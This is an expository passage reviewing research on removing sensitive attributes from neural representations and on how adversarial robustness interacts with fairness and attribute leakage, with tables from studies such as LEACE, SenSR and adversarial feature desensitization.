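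| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% | 57.3% | 70.3% |

The simplest probe, which labels each example based on the most similar ones, detected the most leakage on both datasets. On DIAL, it beat guessing by about seven points, while the neural network beat guessing by less than three.

A statistical test confirmed that some dependence between the code and race remained. Simai and colleagues ran the test on 20 separate samples of tweets. It never detected dependence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of the 20, when about one false alarm would be expected. Their main results also come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

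### Proved limits on erasure

A linear eraser can equalise the group averages over everyone, or separately among people with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when the attribute and the task label are associated, even a linear eraser cannot do both without also removing all linear information about the task.

In the paper's medical example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, and the private attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. Suppose 60% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 30% of those without, and the representation reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies. If the representation averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, it averages 0.6 for patients with a tube and 0.3 for those without, so a linear probe can still detect the tube.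 These last two averages can be equal only if the averages for the two diagnoses are equal, which hides the diagnosis from linear classifiers.

On the real X-rays, LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet probes could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost task accuracy and leaked about as much within each diagnosis. By design, it doesn't remove what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. In the invented example, someone who knew only the diagnosis could predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.65.

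Nonlinear erasure also lowers task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are associated. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on tweets until probes could predict race with only 55% accuracy. When both racial groups were equally common among happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

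No one yet knows whether it is possible to build an efficient eraser that defeats every nonlinear probe and keeps the other content. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that this is intractable without detailed knowledge of the process that generated the data. They point out that a representation could, in the worst case, contain the attribute in encrypted form, which an eraser would have no practical way to find.

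## Do robustness and attribute removal help or hinder each other?

Training a network to resist attacks can work against fairness and privacy. It widens the gaps in accuracy between classes, and in one experiment it made people's gender easier to infer from a face-recognition network. But methods for robustness can also help with attribute removal, and vice versa. Searching for harmful changes can teach a network to ignore an attribute, and an attribute adversary can help a network resist attacks. However, the researchers who proposed these combinations tested each one for only one of the two aims.

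### Robust training widens the gaps between classes

An average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and then with PGD at ε = 8/255. All ten classes have the same number of images, so unequal amounts of data cannot explain the differences:

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
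|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The ordinary network had no robust accuracy on any class. PGD training raised robust accuracy on cars by 65.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points, but on cats it raised robust accuracy by only 17.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 23.5. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps between classes with a wider network, with ℓ2 attacks, with randomised smoothing and on SVHN.

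They used a simple problem to show that this is more than a side effect of lower average accuracy. Each example is a single number. The numbers average −3 with a standard deviation of 1 in an easy class, and +3 with a standard deviation of 2 in a hard class. The most accurate cut-off, −0.78, misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard class.

An attacker with ε = 1 can move every number one unit towards the other class. That is one standard deviation for the easy class but half of one for the hard class, so the most robust cut-off lies further from the easy class, at −0.34. With this cut-off, the error rate on unaltered examples falls to 0.4% in the easy class and rises to 4.7% in the hard one. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the gap between the two classes' error rates more than doubles.

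The same classes tend to be weak in networks trained by different methods. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench using a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter each answer. Cats had the lowest average score in 76% of the networks. More robust networks also tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. Scale may explain some of this, because doubling every class's score would double the gap without changing the ratio between classes.

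### Narrowing the gaps

Xu and colleagues' remedy starts from a PGD-trained network and limits how far any class's error may exceed the average, to 5 points, for example. The limit applies separately to natural error and boundary error, the two parts of robust error that TRADES distinguishes. The trainer regularly measures both on held-out images. If a class's natural error is over the limit, the trainer gives that error more weight in the loss. If its boundary error is over the limit, the trainer can give that error more weight, train the class on attacks with a larger ε (up to 16/255), or do both.

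| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.5% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| More weight on boundary error | 84.0% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Larger ε | 83.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Extra weight alone has limited effect on robustness. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, that error fell but the natural error rose. A larger ε reduced the boundary error without raising the natural error. On SVHN, combining extra weight with a larger ε raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 26.3% to 36.0% and also improved average clean accuracy. All these figures come from PGD attacks, so stronger attacks might reduce the gains.

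*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the gap between classes by changing the labels. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the correct label. A first experiment instead used targets of 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes was 30.2% and 39.1%, compared with 24.2% and 30.9% for a network trained with a target of 0.80 for every class, and the average barely changed. This shows that gaps between classes can shrink considerably without a large loss in average robustness, although *FERD* (2025) describes large gaps as an inevitable result of improving overall robustness.

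Differences in robust accuracy between classes can produce differences between groups of people. Suppose 80% of one group's images belong to a class with 17.3% robust accuracy and the rest to a class with 65.7%, while the other group has the opposite mix. The groups' robust accuracies would then be 27% and 56%, even if the network had the same robust accuracy for both groups within each class.

### Robust face classifiers reveal more about gender

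Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, tested what an outsider can learn about the people a face-recognition network can identify. The outsider has no photographs of these people and sees only the network's logits. To infer someone's gender, the outsider:

1. Takes photographs of strangers and uses an image generator to make a female and a male version of each, changing as little else as possible.
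2. Runs both versions through the network and compares their logits for the person of interest.
3. Adds the difference to a running total for the gender with the higher logit. If the female version gets 2.1 and the male version 1.6, the female total rises by 0.5.
4. Repeats this for 100 pairs and chooses the gender with the higher total.

The networks identified 530 people, half of them women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack inferred gender correctly for 93.1% of people when applied to ordinary networks and 96.6% when applied to networks trained with PGD at ε = 4/255. The robust networks revealed more about gender even though their clean accuracy was lower, at 88.1% compared with 94.9%.

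Struppek and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely more on features people can recognise. Small pixel changes can disrupt the faint patterns that ordinary networks use, but they can hardly change a person's apparent gender, so gender remains a useful clue to identity under attack. An analysis of which pixels affected the output supports this idea, because eyes and hair mattered more to a robust network, while general areas of skin mattered more to an ordinary one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) also describes evidence that robust networks' internal representations are closer to human intuition, but treats this as unconfirmed.

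In this experiment, robust training may only have made gender easier to read from the logits, without making the network encode more information about it. On a different set of faces, an attack with full access to an ordinary network inferred gender perfectly, so that network already encoded gender. Struppek and colleagues measured leakage through the network's outputs rather than with a probe on its hidden layers, and they compared robust and ordinary networks only for gender.

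### Treating a change of attribute as the attack

Adversarial training for robustness can also directly improve fairness if the adversary changes a person's attribute instead of pixels. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) compares this to an audit in which someone changes the names on a stack of CVs and checks whether a screening system's results get worse. Its method, SenSR, runs a similar audit throughout training.

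The trainer first chooses sensitive directions, such as those along which the embeddings of first names differ. The distance between two inputs ignores any difference along these directions:

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′)

Here Σ is a projection that deletes the sensitive directions. If an input has two numbers and the first is sensitive, the distance from (1, 5) to (4, 5) is 0, while the distance from (1, 5) to (1, 7) is 2. The training problem is:

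min over θ of max over P with W(P, data) ≤ ε of E_P[L(θ, x, y)]

P is an altered version of the training data with the same labels. W is the smallest average squared distance the examples must move to turn the original data into P. Changing a name counts as zero distance, so the network has to give the right answer whatever the name is. The limit ε restricts all other changes on average over the dataset, not for each input separately.

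An attack similar to PGD looks for each altered example by searching for the x that maximises L(θ, x, y) − λ × d(x, xᵢ)², where xᵢ is the original input. The trainer raises λ if the average squared distance exceeds ε and lowers it if the average is below ε. The trainer then updates the network on the altered examples, as in PGD training.

Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small network to classify words as positive or negative from their GloVe embeddings, then used it to score first names. The race gap is the difference in average score between names typical of white and African-American people, and the gender gap is the same difference between female and male names. The last column compares the scores of two sentences, one suggesting Italian food and the other Mexican food. SenSR learned its sensitive directions from a list of baby names, without any information about race or gender.

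| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Food gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust to small changes in any direction | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary, after deleting the sensitive directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

General robustness helped fairness here, since the second method reduced all three gaps without any information about which directions were sensitive. SenSR reduced them much further, but its results depended on the choice of directions. When Yurochkin and colleagues defined the directions with the same names they used for testing, the race gap fell to 0.11 but the food gap was 1.11.

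SenSR lost more accuracy on the Adult dataset, where balanced accuracy over high and low earners fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. But 93.4% of its predictions stayed the same when "husband" was changed to "wife" or vice versa, up from 84.8%. The adversarial method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell more than halved the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, but only 80.7% of its predictions stayed the same after that change. Making groups' error rates more similar can therefore leave individual predictions dependent on the attribute.

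SenSR protects predictions against changes along the chosen directions, but it does not remove the attribute from the representation. Suppose a hidden layer produces two numbers, one that records gender and one that is useful for the task. If the final layer gives the first number a weight of zero, changing a person's gender never changes the prediction, yet a probe on the hidden layer can predict gender perfectly. Anyone who reuses the representation for another task can then use gender.

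### Treating the attack as an attribute

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) uses attribute removal to make a network robust, by training it to hide whether an input has been attacked. If clean and attacked images have the same distribution of representations, the task head should be about as accurate on both. The theorem behind domain-adversarial training supports this, with clean images as the labelled source domain and attacked images as the new domain.

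For each batch, PGD makes an attacked copy of every image. Three updates follow:

1. The encoder and task head change to lower the classification loss on the clean images.
2. The adversary changes to distinguish clean representations from attacked ones more accurately. It also receives the correct label, so it compares attacked cats with clean cats.
3. The encoder changes to make the adversary mistake attacked representations for clean ones.

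The third update replaces gradient reversal with the loss ln(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the adversary's score for an attacked image and a positive score means "clean". The loss is 3.05 when D is −3, which is a confident classification of the image as attacked, and 0.69 when D is 0, which favors neither class. A second version uses the loss from Wasserstein GANs, a type of generative adversarial network whose gradients are less likely to vanish when the adversary is strong.

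The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε of about 8/255, depend heavily on the attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Feature desensitization, first version | 86.8% | 44.4% | 34.5% |
| Feature desensitization, Wasserstein version | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

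The Wasserstein version was 6 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD but 6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with drops of 10 for TRADES and 4 for PGD training, which suggests that masked gradients explain much of its lead under PGD. Its clean accuracy was 4 points higher than that of TRADES, and training took only 4% longer.

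Bashivan and colleagues expected the method to work against unfamiliar attacks because it lowers the theorem's upper bound on the error. In support, the adversary's ability to distinguish clean from attacked representations closely predicted how much accuracy the network lost, even under attacks not used in training. However, as with other attributes, a trained adversary may miss differences between the two sets of representations. The bound also applies to only one distribution of attacked images at a time, so a low bound for PGD images does not guarantee a low error on AutoAttack images.

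A representation can hide whether an image was attacked and still reveal personal attributes. If an attack changes neither men's nor women's representations, the adversary can detect it no better than chance, but a probe may still distinguish men from women. On CIFAR-10, nine directions accounted for 99% of the variation in the representation. Such a compact representation might retain less information about attributes unrelated to the task, but Bashivan and colleagues did not test this.

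### Measuring both in the same network

Removing an attribute does not by itself keep predictions fair under attack. Suppose 60% of each group has Z = 1 and a classifier accepts everyone with Z = 1. If an attacker can change Z to 0 for a quarter of the accepted people in one group, that group's acceptance rate falls to 45%, creating a parity gap of 0.15.

*To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) examines attacks on fairness as well as accuracy. Its datasets include Adult and COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. For the same models under attack, the paper reports accuracy, equalized odds, and each racial group's true positive and true negative rates. These measures are all based on predictions, so they cannot be used to tell whether the hidden layers still encode race.

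None of these studies measured all three of robust accuracy, gaps between demographic groups and attribute leakage from the representation in the same network. A direct test would train the same architecture four times, with ordinary training, attacked inputs, an attribute adversary, and both attacked inputs and the adversary. It would then compare each group's accuracy under AutoAttack and train new probes to predict the attribute from the representations of clean and attacked inputs. Both kinds of input are needed because an encoder trained to remove an attribute from the representations of clean inputs may reveal it again when an attack shifts the representation.
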